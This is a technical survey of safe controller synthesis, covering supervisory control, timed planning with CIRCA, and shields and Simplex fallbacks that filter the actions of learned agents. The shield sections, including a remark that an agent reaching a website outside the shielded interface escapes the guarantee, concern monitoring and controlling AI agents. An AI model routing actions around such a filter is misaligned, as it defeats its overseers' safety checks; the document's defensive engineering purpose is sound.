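The basic synthesis problem is trivial for controllers that can only forbid actions. Ehlers and colleagues point out that it is enough to test the controller that forbids everything it can. If that controller is safe, the problem is solved. If it is unsafe, so is every other controller, because the others allow more behaviour. A maximally permissive controller forbids less and leaves the car free to drive, but it doesn't ensure that the car does so.

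### How the three traditions set up the game

Supervisory control, reactive synthesis and AI planning all solve some version of this game. They differ in what each player may do and in what they require beyond safety so that the system gets something done. In supervisory control, for example, the designer *marks* the states in which a task is complete and requires the controlled system to be *non-blocking*, meaning that every state it can reach has a path to a marked state.

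| | Supervisory control | Reactive synthesis | Planning with nondeterministic actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves | The system generates events, and the supervisor can disable the controllable ones | At each step the environment sets the inputs and the controller sets the outputs | The agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of its outcomes |
| What counts as success | No forbidden behaviour, and a marked state always within reach | Every endless run satisfies a temporal formula | The agent reaches a goal |
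| Usual assumption about the environment | It does only what the model allows | Whatever the formula states | It is fair |
| What the algorithm returns | The most permissive supervisor | Any one correct controller | One plan |

Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can take options away but cannot make things happen. In the car, a supervisor would handle $(3,3)$ by disabling "accelerate" and "coast". That protects the car only if it then brakes. If the car can keep rolling whatever the supervisor does, coasting is an uncontrollable event, and the safe region shrinks from 20 states to the six in which the car stands still. Before using a guarantee from supervisory control, an engineer therefore has to check that the events it relies on will happen.

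Planning researchers sometimes reserve the term "safe state" for states like these six. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) call a state safe if outside events alone cannot turn it into a dead end, from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. In one of their examples, an underwater robot collects samples in an area where passing ships may destroy it. Their method looks for short sequences of actions that lead from one safe state to the next and work whatever the ships do. They don't compute a complete plan because any set of events that don't interfere with one another may occur after each action, and ten such events can give 1,024 outcomes.

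#### Non-blocking

In the car example, let the only marked state be $(0,0)$, in which the car is parked at the wall. The plan that keeps the car still at $(5,0)$ is then blocking. The maximally permissive controller is non-blocking, because the car can still drive to the wall from every safe state. The non-blocking requirement has a single most permissive solution whenever it has any solution, unlike the requirement that the car must eventually reach the wall.

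The algorithm has to do more work because deleting a state to keep the system safe can cut another state off from every marked state, and deleting that state may expose yet another to an uncontrollable event. It therefore alternates between the two checks until neither finds a state to delete. For a system with $n$ states and a specification with $m$, Ehlers and colleagues give a worst-case time proportional to $n^2m^2$. This drops to $nm$ in some special cases, such as when every cycle in the system passes through a marked state.

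An engineer can also lose the non-blocking property when turning the supervisor into a program. *Synthesizing Deterministic Controllers in Supervisory Control* (Morgenstern and Schneider, 2005) describes a system that can start task A or task B but breaks down if both run at once. The supervisor prevents the breakdown and allows either task to start when the system is idle. The marked state is the one in which task B is running, so a program that must choose one command per state and always chooses to start A never reaches it.

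Safety doesn't have this problem, since any selection from the allowed actions is still safe. Morgenstern and Schneider solve it by imposing a stronger requirement that every run must visit a marked state. Their algorithm keeps only the commands that bring the system closer to a marked state, so the program can pick any of them.

#### Fairness

In planning, a *strong* plan reaches the goal within a bounded number of steps, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A *strong-cyclic* plan may have to retry an action, but the goal remains reachable from every state the plan can lead to. This reachability requirement has the same structure as the non-blocking condition, with the goal as the marked state. In a logic that can express alternative futures, both conditions are written $\mathbf{AG}\,\mathbf{EF}\,\mathit{goal}$, which means that on every run, at every moment, some continuation reaches the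 goal. Linear temporal logic, the usual language of reactive synthesis, cannot express this because each of its formulas is evaluated on one run at a time.

Planners add *fairness*, the assumption that if an action is taken in the same state infinitely often, each of its outcomes occurs infinitely often. Under this assumption, a plan that can always still reach the goal eventually does. For example, fairness would rule out the cat wandering between rooms 1 and 3 forever. The cat could go on to room 2 each time it is in room 1, so it would eventually go home. D'Ippolito and colleagues observe that planners had long relied on fairness without writing it into the problem, and they formalize it so that strong-cyclic plans are exactly the solutions.

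Fairness makes no difference to the safe region, because the environment can cause a failure in finitely many moves and still behave fairly afterwards. A car at $(0,2)$ is unsafe even on a fair road, since a single weak response from the brakes is enough to cause a failure. A safety guarantee therefore still holds if the fairness assumption turns out to be false, while a guarantee that the system will eventually reach its goal may not.

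#### Moving between the traditions

Ehlers and colleagues translate the basic supervisory control problem, in polynomial time, into a reactive synthesis problem in which the solver must return the most permissive strategy. For systems that never terminate, *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (Majumdar and Schmuck, 2020) reduces supervisory control to a game in which the controller must meet its own requirement while always leaving the environment a way to meet a second requirement.

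Schmalz and Jain show how a planner built to reach goals can solve a safety problem. They add an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action taken outside the failure states, and they make each failure state a dead end. Under fairness, a plan is then guaranteed to reach the artificial goal eventually if and only if it can never enter a failure state.

The published complexity figures use different measures of input size, which can exaggerate the differences between the traditions. According to D'Ippolito and colleagues, planning with nondeterministic actions takes exponential time in the worst case, and synthesis from linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time. Both times are measured against the length of a compact description, such as a list of yes-or-no facts and rules. The safety algorithm takes time linear in the number of transitions, which can itself be exponential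 in the length of such a description.

### When the starting state is losing

Suppose the car starts at $(2,3)$. The algorithm finds that no controller can guarantee safety, and its record of deletions shows why. It deleted $(2,3)$ in round two because weak braking leads to $(0,2)$, which it had deleted in round one because weak braking there ends in a crash. The environment's winning strategy is therefore weak braking twice in a row. An engineer can then change the problem rather than look for a better controller.

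One option is to change the actuators. If better brakes always reduce speed by 2, braking at $(2,3)$ leads to $(1,1)$, which is safe, and the only losing state left is $(0,3)$.

Another option is to add an assumption, for instance that the brakes never respond weakly twice in a row. From $(2,3)$, a weak response leads to $(0,2)$, and the next response must be strong, which stops the car at the wall. The model needs one more variable to record the last response. The guarantee now depends on the assumption about the brakes, which somebody has to test.

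The designer can also relax the requirement. If the car may touch the wall at speed 1, the worst case from $(2,3)$ is a gentle bump. The owners of the car and the wall have to decide whether that is acceptable, since no algorithm can determine it.

Specifications written as formulas can hide the same kind of problem, even when the formula is short. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that must respond to a button press by grinding for two steps and then brewing for three, with the grinder off while it brews. If the user presses the button in two successive steps, the machine must grind in step three to respond to the second press, but the grinder must be off in that step because the machine is brewing for the first. No controller can satisfy both requirements, so the specification is *unrealisable*.

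The specification would pass a test for contradictions, since a machine can satisfy it if the user presses the button once. Realisability is a stronger condition, because the controller must satisfy the specification for every sequence of inputs.

Ehlers and colleagues offer two repairs. One adds the assumption that nobody presses the button while the machine is working, which is reasonable if the hardware blocks or ignores such presses. The other requires only that the machine *eventually* grinds and brews after each press. This makes the specification realisable, but it may be weaker than the designer intended. It sets no limit on the delay, and a machine that makes one cup after ten presses satisfies it.

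## Guaranteeing that reactions come in time

In the car example, the car waits for its controller before each move. A real car keeps rolling while its computer reads the sensors and works the brakes. When the car is two cells from the wall at speed 2, braking is the only safe action. If the brakes respond one turn late, the car coasts to the wall, still at speed 2, and crashes even though the reaction plan was right.

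### How delay shrinks the safe region

Suppose that every command takes effect $k$ turns after the controller sends it, and that the car coasts until the first command arrives. A car at speed $v$ then covers $kv$ cells before it starts to brake, so a state is safe exactly when

$$d \ge kv + \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

| Delay in turns | Safe distances at speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 | Safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
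| 0 | all | 1 or more | 3 or more | 20 |
| 1 | 1 or more | 3 or more | none | 14 |
| 2 | 2 or more | 5 | none | 11 |
| 6 | none | none | none | 6 |

The six states that survive every delay are those in which the car stands still.

The controller must now also remember which command is pending. With a delay of one turn, a car at $(2,2)$ is safe if the pending command is to brake, but not if it is to coast. The controller must also choose the next command before it can observe how well the brakes grip. If the brake command is pending, the car will be at either $(1,1)$ or $(2,0)$ when the next command takes effect. Accelerating is safe only at $(2,0)$, so the controller has to coast or brake. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the general situation, in which the controller can determine which states are possible but not which one the car will be in when its action takes effect. In this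 example, braking is safe in every safe state. If one outcome instead required a swerve to the left and the other a swerve to the right, no single command would be safe for both.

*Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) describes two algorithms for a fixed delay. One adds the queue of pending commands to the state and solves the resulting game as if there were no delay. With three actions and a delay of six turns, this can multiply the number of states by 3^6, or 729. The other solves the game for gradually longer delays and shrinks it along the way, which is possible because a state that is lost at one delay is also lost at every longer one (*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, 2023). Deciding whether the controller can win at every delay is PSPACE-complete, according to *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023), so all known algorithms take exponential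 time in the worst case.

Delay can also make an action dangerous because the information behind it is out of date. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a controller that demolishes a building with explosives once sensors on the doors show that nobody is inside. Somebody may walk in between the check and the explosion, so they propose placing a ring of sensors around the building. If the ring is 10 metres away and nobody runs faster than 10 metres per second, a clear reading stays valid for one second, and the charges must go off within that time.

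### Clocks

Measuring deadlines in turns is awkward when some are much longer than others. The robot arm in Musliner and colleagues' example has 30 seconds to press a button after an emergency light comes on. It must also clear each part from the end of a conveyor belt before the next part pushes it off.

A *timed automaton* is a model with states, transitions and a finite set of clocks. All the clocks advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero, and conditions on the clocks determine when a transition is possible. The emergency light needs one clock, $x$:

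$$\text{calm} \xrightarrow{\ \text{light comes on},\ x := 0\ } \text{alert} \xrightarrow{\ x \ge 30\ } \text{failure}$$

Pressing the button takes the system from *alert* back to *calm*. If the arm does nothing, failure becomes possible after 30 seconds, and a guarantee has to treat it as if it will happen then. In the model, this *timing failure* is an ordinary failure state that the system reaches by waiting too long.

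A state can also have an upper limit on a clock, which forces the system to leave before the clock passes that limit. For example, a device that takes between 45 and 90 seconds to warm up can leave the state *warming* once its clock reaches 45, and must leave by 90. Clocks can take any real value, so a timed automaton has infinitely many combinations of state and clock values. Verifiers group clock values that allow the same future behaviour, which leaves finitely many cases to check.

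### CIRCA

CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, builds reaction plans and guarantees that they meet their deadlines. It runs its planner and its executor on separate processors. The planner's search can take an unpredictable amount of time, while the executor only repeats a fixed schedule of *test-action pairs*, each with a condition to check and an action to take if the condition holds.

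One such pair tells the robot arm to put a rectangular part in the box if the arm is holding one. The test takes up to 0.2 seconds and the action up to 2.5. The planner calculated that the executor must run the pair at least every 11.2 seconds to be ready for the next part. In the worst case this reaction uses about 24 per cent of the executor's time, and the other guaranteed reactions have to fit into the rest. If they don't fit, CIRCA can look for a different plan or leave less important reactions without a guarantee.

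The planner has no safety deadline, because the current plan can keep the system safe indefinitely while the planner works on the next one. This requires an environment where the system can stall. For example, a mobile robot can halt, and the arm can stack parts of an unfamiliar shape on a table until it has a plan for packing them.

Goldman, Musliner and Pelican, in *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers*, describe four types of transition in CIRCA's models:

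| Type | What it represents | Earliest time | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | a sudden change from outside, such as the light coming on | immediately | may never happen |
| Temporal | a process that the plan may have to stop, such as a deadline running out | after a known minimum | may never happen |
| Action | something the executor does | after its shortest running time | after one period plus its longest running time |
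| Reliable temporal | a process that the plan can count on, such as a device warming up | after a known minimum | after a known maximum |

The latest time for an action follows from the executor's loop. At worst, the light comes on just after the executor has checked it. The executor notices the light only at the next check, one period $P$ later, and then needs up to $w$ seconds to finish the test and the action. The action *preempts* a transition to failure if it is certain to happen before that transition could:

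$$P + w < \Delta_{\min}$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the shortest time in which failure can occur. If pressing the button takes up to 3.5 seconds, including the test, and failure is possible after 30, the executor must check the light more often than every 26.5 seconds. No action can preempt an event, because $\Delta_{\min}$ is then zero. A plan must therefore keep the system out of any state from which an event leads directly to failure.

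#### Why preemption depends on the whole plan

The 26.5-second figure assumes that the arm is free. If it is carrying a part when the light comes on, it must halt, put the part on the table and press the button. Each step leads to a new state, but the emergency continues across these states, so all three reactions must fit into the same 30 seconds. If the first two take up to 8 and 12 seconds, only 10 remain for the button.

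Goldman and colleagues compare this to throwing a bomb out of a window. To know whether you can do it in time, you need to know both how fast you can throw and how long the timer had been running before you picked the bomb up. Similarly, whether a state is safe may depend on how long the system took to reach it, so changing the planned action in one state may break a guarantee in another.

The original CIRCA subtracted the time already used from the next deadline. Musliner, Krebsbach and colleagues (1998) report in *Issues in Distributed Planning for Real-Time Control* that a later version of the planner handled time too crudely and rejected a fairly large class of safe plans. They then translated CIRCA's models into timed automata, with a clock for each temporal transition, and checked the plans with an existing verifier, Kronos.

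#### The synthesis loop

The planner builds a plan in seven steps:

1. Pick a state that the system can reach and that has no planned action yet. At the start, only the initial states qualify.
2. Choose an action or a reliable process for that state, or choose to do nothing.
3. Run the verifier on the plan so far.
4. If the verifier finds a path to failure, use the path to decide which earlier choice to change.
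5. If the plan is safe so far, work out again which states the system can reach.
6. Stop if all of them have a planned choice.
7. Otherwise, return to step 1.

In step 3, the verifier assumes that every state without a planned choice is safe. A failed check is therefore a reason to change the plan immediately. Until the plan is complete, passing the check does not prove that the plan is safe.

In step 4, CIRCA jumps back to the latest choice that lies on the path to failure. A simple search would undo its latest choice first, even if that choice had nothing to do with the failure. Jumping back saves most of the work. Musliner and Goldman report in *Synthesis-Specific Verification* that without it, all but the simplest problems take days of computing. They also replaced Kronos with a verifier designed for this loop, which cut total verification time from 31.4 to 13.2 seconds in preliminary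 tests.

Unlike the untimed safety algorithm, CIRCA works forwards from the initial states, so it never generates states that its own choices have made unreachable. One version of the robot-arm problem has more than 5,100 states. CIRCA generated 330 of them, and 158 are reachable under the finished plan.

### A spare unit for the Cassini spacecraft

Goldman and colleagues illustrate the planner with the Cassini spacecraft, which had to burn its engine to enter orbit around Saturn. During the burn, the spacecraft relies on an inertial reference unit, a device that tracks its orientation. The published model includes these transitions:

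- The action of switching on a unit takes at most 1 time unit.
- Warming up is a reliable process that takes between 45 and 90.
- A working unit may break at any moment, without warning.
- If the active unit is broken while the engine is burning, failure is possible after 5.

Suppose the engine starts while the backup unit is still off, and the active unit breaks. The controller can switch on the backup, but the backup takes at least 45 time units to warm up, and failure is possible after 5. Checking more often doesn't help, because the warm-up alone takes too long. Shutting down the engine in time would avoid this failure but interrupt the burn the spacecraft needs to enter orbit.

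If the backup is already warm, the controller only has to make it active, which preempts the failure as long as the executor's period plus the switchover time is less than 5 time units. So the backup must be warm before the burn begins, and the controller should start warming it at least 91 time units earlier, 1 for the switch and 90 for the slowest warm-up.

A cold backup is harmless while the engine is off, and starting the engine looks like progress towards the goal. The planner therefore detects the problem only when the verifier returns a path on which the engine starts, the unit breaks and time runs out. It can then go back and revise its decision to start the engine.

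This plan covers one broken unit. If the model also lets the backup break during the burn and there is no third unit, no plan can guarantee both safety and an uninterrupted burn. Goldman, Bryce and colleagues (2018) recall a similar case in *HyCIRCA*, the final report on CIRCA's successor. They gave CIRCA a model of an aircraft whose landing gear could fail, with no way to repair it or to land safely without it. CIRCA quickly found a safe plan, which was to stay on the runway. A later version of CIRCA accepts some risk and estimates its probability.

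### Who wins a race

CIRCA searches for a plan and checks it. Another approach treats timing as part of the game between the controller and the environment. In a *timed game*, each player proposes an action and a delay, and the action with the shorter delay happens. If the environment can cause failure after 5 time units, the controller must propose an action with a delay of less than 5.

The rules must also determine what happens when both players choose to act at the same time. In *Synthesis of Memory-Efficient Real-Time Controllers for Safety Objectives* (2011), the environment decides which of the two actions happens, while in *Timed Parity Games* (2010) either may happen. The two rules are equivalent for a guarantee that must hold in every run, because it must hold whichever action happens. Acting at exactly 5 is therefore too late, which is why CIRCA's condition for preemption uses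 $<$ and not $\le$. The rules must also prevent a player from winning by acting infinitely often within a finite time, which would keep the deadline from ever arriving.

A player in a timed game may propose a delay of zero, which no real controller can achieve. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) therefore studies timed games in which every command takes effect a known time after the controller issues it. In its example, a piston must kick a box only when the box is in front of it. The controller must send the command before the box arrives, so it relies on the model to predict when that will happen.

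Models without clocks also need a rule for who acts first when both the controller and the environment can act. In standard supervisory control, the environment may always act first. *Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (Abd Alrahman, Braberman and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can make an ordinary problem unsolvable. In its example, a drone has to photograph two places, land, and respond to battery warnings. No controller can guarantee a landing, because the environment can send warnings forever and never give the drone a turn. Limiting the number of warnings produced controllers that took off, hovered until the battery ran down and then landed.

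One proposal is to let the controller finish a sequence of actions before the environment moves again, provided that the sequence is finite and the controller then gives way completely. This assumption is reasonable when a fast computer reacts to slow events. For a safety guarantee, it is riskier than the standard rule, because the controller may have no safe action left if the environment moves before the sequence is finished.

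*Logical time control of concurrent DES* (Béchennec, Lime and Roux, 2021) replaces exact timings with labels on some of the environment's actions, because engineers rarely know the timings and solving timed games takes exponential time in the worst case. An *avoidable* action takes some time, so the controller can act first, and an *ineluctable* action will happen eventually unless something aborts it. These labels resemble CIRCA's temporal and reliable temporal transitions without the numbers. The method assumes that an urgent action is fast enough, so somebody still has to measure whether it is.

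### Teams of agents

Goldman, Musliner and Pelican list CIRCA's applications as mobile robots, simulated aircraft, space-probe problems and a fixed-wing model aircraft. The robot arm was simulated. CIRCA's guarantees assume that the longest running times of all tests and actions are known, that the sensors can distinguish states that need different reactions, and that actions always succeed. The published results on planning and verification measure the work needed to find a plan, and don't test those assumptions on hardware.

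When one agent senses a danger and another must respond, their delays add up. If the first agent checks every $P_1$ seconds and takes up to $w_1$ to send a message, the message takes up to $m$ to arrive, and the second agent looks for messages every $P_2$ seconds and takes up to $w_2$ to act, the team preempts the failure only if

$$P_1 + w_1 + m + P_2 + w_2 < \Delta_{\min}$$

This guarantee is impossible if the network has no upper limit on $m$. Planning as a team is also difficult, because one agent's choices can change what the others have to plan for. In 1998, Musliner, Krebsbach and colleagues considered letting agents plan at the same time while exchanging partial plans. When they simulated this by hand, the planners had to work through each shared state together, which removed much of the benefit of planning in parallel.

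The team version, MASA-CIRCA, assigns roles by auction. Musliner and Krebsbach demonstrated it in *Multi-Agent Mission Coordination via Negotiation* with five simulated unmanned fighter aircraft on a mission to destroy a ground target. One aircraft announces each threat or goal, all five submit bids, and the highest bidder has to build a plan for it. A missile site missing from the aircraft's models shot one of them down on the way to the target. The other four reassigned its roles and built new plans within three seconds, then completed the mission.

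The guarantee never covered the aircraft that was lost, since no plan included that missile site. The recovery was impressively quick, but it didn't test what happens if a threat arrives while no aircraft is responsible for it, because the lost aircraft's two roles, attacking the target and watching for heat-seeking missiles on the way home, both belonged to later phases of the mission. The designers had fixed the bids in advance, and the negotiation had no guaranteed time limit. The other aircraft learned of the loss from a dropped network connection, which a jammed radio could also cause.

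### HyCIRCA

A fixed deadline can be a poor summary of a physical process. In one of CIRCA's models, a drone must start its emergency return within 20 time units of a low-fuel warning. But the warning means that a certain amount of fuel is left, and how long that fuel lasts depends on how the drone flies.

HyCIRCA adds a third level of detail. It plans with states alone, checks deadlines with timed automata, and then checks the finished controller against a *hybrid automaton*, which combines states with differential equations for quantities such as fuel and position. The last check uses dReal, a solver that calculates with small, controlled errors. If dReal finds that failure is unreachable, the result is reliable, because the errors can only produce false alarms. However, the check covers only a limited number of state changes and a limited time in each state. Goldman and colleagues planned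 to run dReal throughout the search, but it was too slow, so they used it only on controllers that had passed the timed check.

Their clearest measurements come from a game in which an agent crosses a grid while wind may push it off the edge. The wind can move the agent after it has sensed its position, so it may carry out an action meant for a different square. On a nine-by-nine grid, better guidance for the search cut planning time from 96 to 30 seconds. With a simpler way of writing the model, it cut the time from 27 to 3.4 seconds. These times don't include the hybrid check.

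In a separate comparison, HyCIRCA's mission planner, which chooses the tasks that the controllers carry out, was also faster than a rival planner on the larger problems. Goldman and colleagues simplified their firefighting drones to move in one dimension for this comparison. The report has the placeholder "FIXME" where the number of trials should be.

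## Filtering the actions of a learned agent

CIRCA builds its own controller, whereas a learned agent already has one, a neural network that nobody can check row by row. A designer can leave the network unchanged and check its actions instead, by computing the safe region from a model of the environment and letting the agent act freely inside that region. For the car in front of the wall, the table of allowed actions is already a complete shield.

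### Why the guarantee covers any policy

That table allows only the actions that cannot lead out of the safe region $W$, so a car that starts in $W$ and keeps to the table never crashes. The proof assumes nothing about how the policy picks actions. The policy can be random, badly trained or hostile, and it can change from one step to the next, so the proof still holds however much further training the policy gets.

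An agent that has learned only to accelerate hits the wall on its third move from $(5,0)$. Suppose a shield replaces every forbidden action with braking. The agent accelerates to $(4,1)$ and then to $(2,2)$, where the shield brakes for it. After a few more moves and replacements, the car is standing at the wall, undamaged, although the agent itself still drives badly.

The proof holds only if the model is correct, the state is read correctly, and every action passes through the shield. The last condition is easy to overlook with software. If the booking agent can also open the airline's website in a browser, a shield on the official interface guarantees nothing about what the agent does on the website.

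### From circuits to learning agents

The idea of synthesising such a shield comes from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, wanted to protect circuits that are too complex to verify or that come from a supplier who keeps the source code secret. In their example, a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road may take account of the time of day, the weather and the neighbouring lights. The shield enforces just three rules:

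- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three, so Bloem and colleagues also require *minimum interference*: the shield may change an output only when necessary, and as little as possible. Schneider's monitors could halt a program and edit automata could hold an action back, but a circuit has to produce an output at every step. When an error could have been corrected in several ways, the shield keeps track of all of them until later outputs show which state the controller is in. It may deviate from the controller for at most $k$ steps in a row. If a second error occurs during that time, it enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its changes.

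*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The shield is on from the first trial, so the agent can learn without making dangerous errors.

The model of the environment used to compute a shield can leave out almost everything the agent has to learn. In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and has to keep energy use low, but the model has no variable for energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second, an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank can gain 6 litres in three seconds, and forbids closing it below 4 litres,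 because the tank can lose 3 litres in that time. The resulting game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

### Before or after the choice

A *pre-shield* acts before the agent chooses and offers it only safe actions. A *post-shield* acts after the choice and replaces an unsafe action. This is what each does when the car is at $(3,2)$, where coasting and braking are safe and accelerating is not:

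| Step | Pre-shield | Post-shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shield looks up the safe actions | The agent proposes an action, say "accelerate" |
| 2 | The shield offers "coast" and "brake" | The shield finds that "accelerate" is unsafe |
| 3 | The agent picks one of the two | The shield substitutes "brake" |
| 4 | The car moves, and the agent receives a reward for its choice | The car moves, and the agent receives a reward for an action it did not propose |

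Pre-shields and post-shields give the same protection. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert one into the other. The pre-shield's list then consists of the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged.

Pre-shields and post-shields differ more in practice. With a pre-shield, the agent wastes no trials on forbidden actions, but its learning algorithm must accept a list of permitted actions that changes at every step. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield, but someone must decide which action it substitutes for an unsafe one. It could always brake, choose the safest action available, or choose the safe action that the agent rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked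 safe action.

The reward in the last row of the table complicates learning. If the agent assigns a punishment to the proposal "accelerate", it learns to avoid such proposals. If it instead credits "accelerate" with the reward that braking earned, it has no reason to stop proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, because even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

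Punishment also hurt performance in their experiments. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones. Agents that were punished, or that proposed a single action, learned a worse path.

A learning algorithm can still converge when a shield filters its actions. The environment and the shield together form a new environment of the same type, so an algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments also converges in this one. However, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state. At a water level of 50 litres, for example, whether the valve may close depends on how long ago it opened, so an agent that saw only the water level would find that the same command sometimes worked and sometimes didn't. A post-shield must also choose substitute actions by a rule that doesn't change during training.

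### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the agent's score. The agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A robot with only a camera would have to estimate such quantities, so the guarantee would depend on how accurate the estimates were.

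Few people who train agents have used shields since. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this mainly to a lack of tools that fit into standard training software. Their library TempestPy computes a shield from a model and attaches it to a training environment with a few lines of Python. A companion package, MiniGridSafe, adds slippery tiles and moving adversaries to a popular set of small grid worlds and automatically generates the model for each world.

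For every state and action, TempestPy calculates the probability of failure if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks actions whose failure probability is above a threshold that the user sets. A threshold of zero gives the type of shield described so far, and a later section covers shields that tolerate some risk.

Pranger and Könighofer ran two experiments with pre-shields, and averaged five training runs for each setting:

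| | Slippery cliff | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | a probability of 0.1 of slipping north or south, with lava nearby | a patrolling opponent that can catch the agent |
| Thresholds | 0.01 and 0.001 | 0 |
| Rewards | 1 for the goal, −1 for lava | 1 for the goal, −1 for being caught, −0.01 per step |
| With a shield | high reward early in training, few falls | quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent |
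| Without a shield | reasonable reward, but falls throughout training | low reward, and ever more captures |

The unshielded agent's result on the cliff is the more instructive one, because its reward alone would have suggested that it had learned the task. But both experiments favor shields, because the software generates the model from the same definition as the world. The model is therefore correct by construction, and the experiments don't test shields whose models are wrong. TempestPy also has to list every state, which limits it to small worlds. With several learning agents, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses contracts to address this problem, which a later section discusses.

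### Simplex and the fallback controller

Computing $W$ means solving a game over every possible controller. Engineers often have one simple controller that they already trust, and the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, uses it as a fallback. The architecture adds an unverified main controller and switching logic that selects which of the two is in charge. The proof has to cover only the fallback controller and the switching logic.

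Switching when the main controller is about to cause a failure is too late, as it would be for the car at $(0,2)$. As before, $T(s,a)$ is the set of states that action $a$ may lead to from $s$. To find the right moment, let $B(s)$ be the action that the fallback controller takes in state $s$, and let $R$ be the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. The deletion algorithm for the safe region also computes $R$, with only one action to consider in each state:

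$$R_0 = S \setminus F, \qquad R_{k+1} = \{\, s \in R_k : T(s,B(s)) \subseteq R_k \,\}$$

The switching logic lets the main controller's action $a$ through only if

$$T(s,a) \subseteq R$$

and otherwise executes $B(s)$. If the system is in $R$ now, it will be in $R$ after the next step as well. An action that passes the test leads only to states in $R$, and so does the fallback's action, by the definition of $R$. In words, whatever happens after the next action, the fallback controller must still be able to keep the system safe.

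For the car, a fallback that always brakes is as good as any, and $R$ is the whole safe region of 20 states. If the fallback takes one turn to engage, during which the car coasts, it can guarantee safety from only 14 states, the same ones that were safe with a one-turn delay in the previous section. The main controller may then no longer accelerate from $(4,1)$ to $(2,2)$, although a fallback that engaged immediately could stop the car safely from $(2,2)$. A better fallback controller therefore gives the main controller more freedom, even if the fallback never has to take over.

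A shield corrects one action at a time, while a Simplex fallback often keeps control until the danger has passed. The fallback can safely return control as soon as the main controller's next action passes the test, but the two controllers may then alternate at every step, so designers usually wait for a larger safety margin.

When the states are too numerous to list, the switching logic can predict the fallback's path from the next state and check that it ends somewhere safe. (Barrier functions, which a later section explains, can replace this prediction with an inequality.)

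The F-16 fighter has a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to field in 2014. The main controller is the pilot. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. It uses the predicted path rather than altitude alone because an aircraft in a steep dive can be in more danger than one flying level much lower down. The system waits until the last moment to intervene because fighter pilots often need to fly low and would not tolerate frequent interruptions. Its protection depends on the accuracy of the map and the predicted path.

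### Verifying the agent again after it learns

Filtering an agent's actions does not show whether the agent has learned something sensible. The alternative is to verify the agent itself after every change. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) proposes this for agents whose plans are finite automata. The agents verify their plans before deployment, edit them as conditions change, and verify them again after each edit. If a check fails, they repair the plan or choose a different edit.

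Her example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Verifying this from scratch takes time that grows exponentially with the number of agents, so Gordon looked for edits that cannot break a property and need no new check. For properties that forbid an action or a combination of actions, she found the following:

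| Edit to a plan | A single plan | Several agents, each editing its own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | always safe | always safe |
| Move a condition to another existing transition from the same state, or to a loop at that state | always safe | needs a new check |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | needs a new check | needs a new check |

Deletions are safe because they only remove behaviours, and the old proof already covers the ones that remain. But a deletion can remove every behaviour, so the agent should check that its plan still does something. The middle row changes with several agents because widening a condition in one agent's plan can add a transition to the joint plan, which may let the agents reach combinations of states they could not reach before.

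For edits that need a new check, Gordon developed algorithms that recheck only what the edit could have affected. In her tests, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

Gordon considered run-time checks as an alternative and objected that blocking an action gives no assurance that the rest of the plan is good, as the always-accelerating car illustrates. But her results apply only to edits that change one identifiable part of a plan, and a training step on a neural network usually changes many weights slightly. Developers would therefore have to verify the whole network after each update, which can take far more work than keeping a filter whose proof doesn't depend on the weights.

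### What goes wrong, and how it shows in the logs

Most problems with a shield do not show up in a log of executed actions, because the shield approved all of those actions. A useful log also records the state, the action the agent proposed and what happened next.

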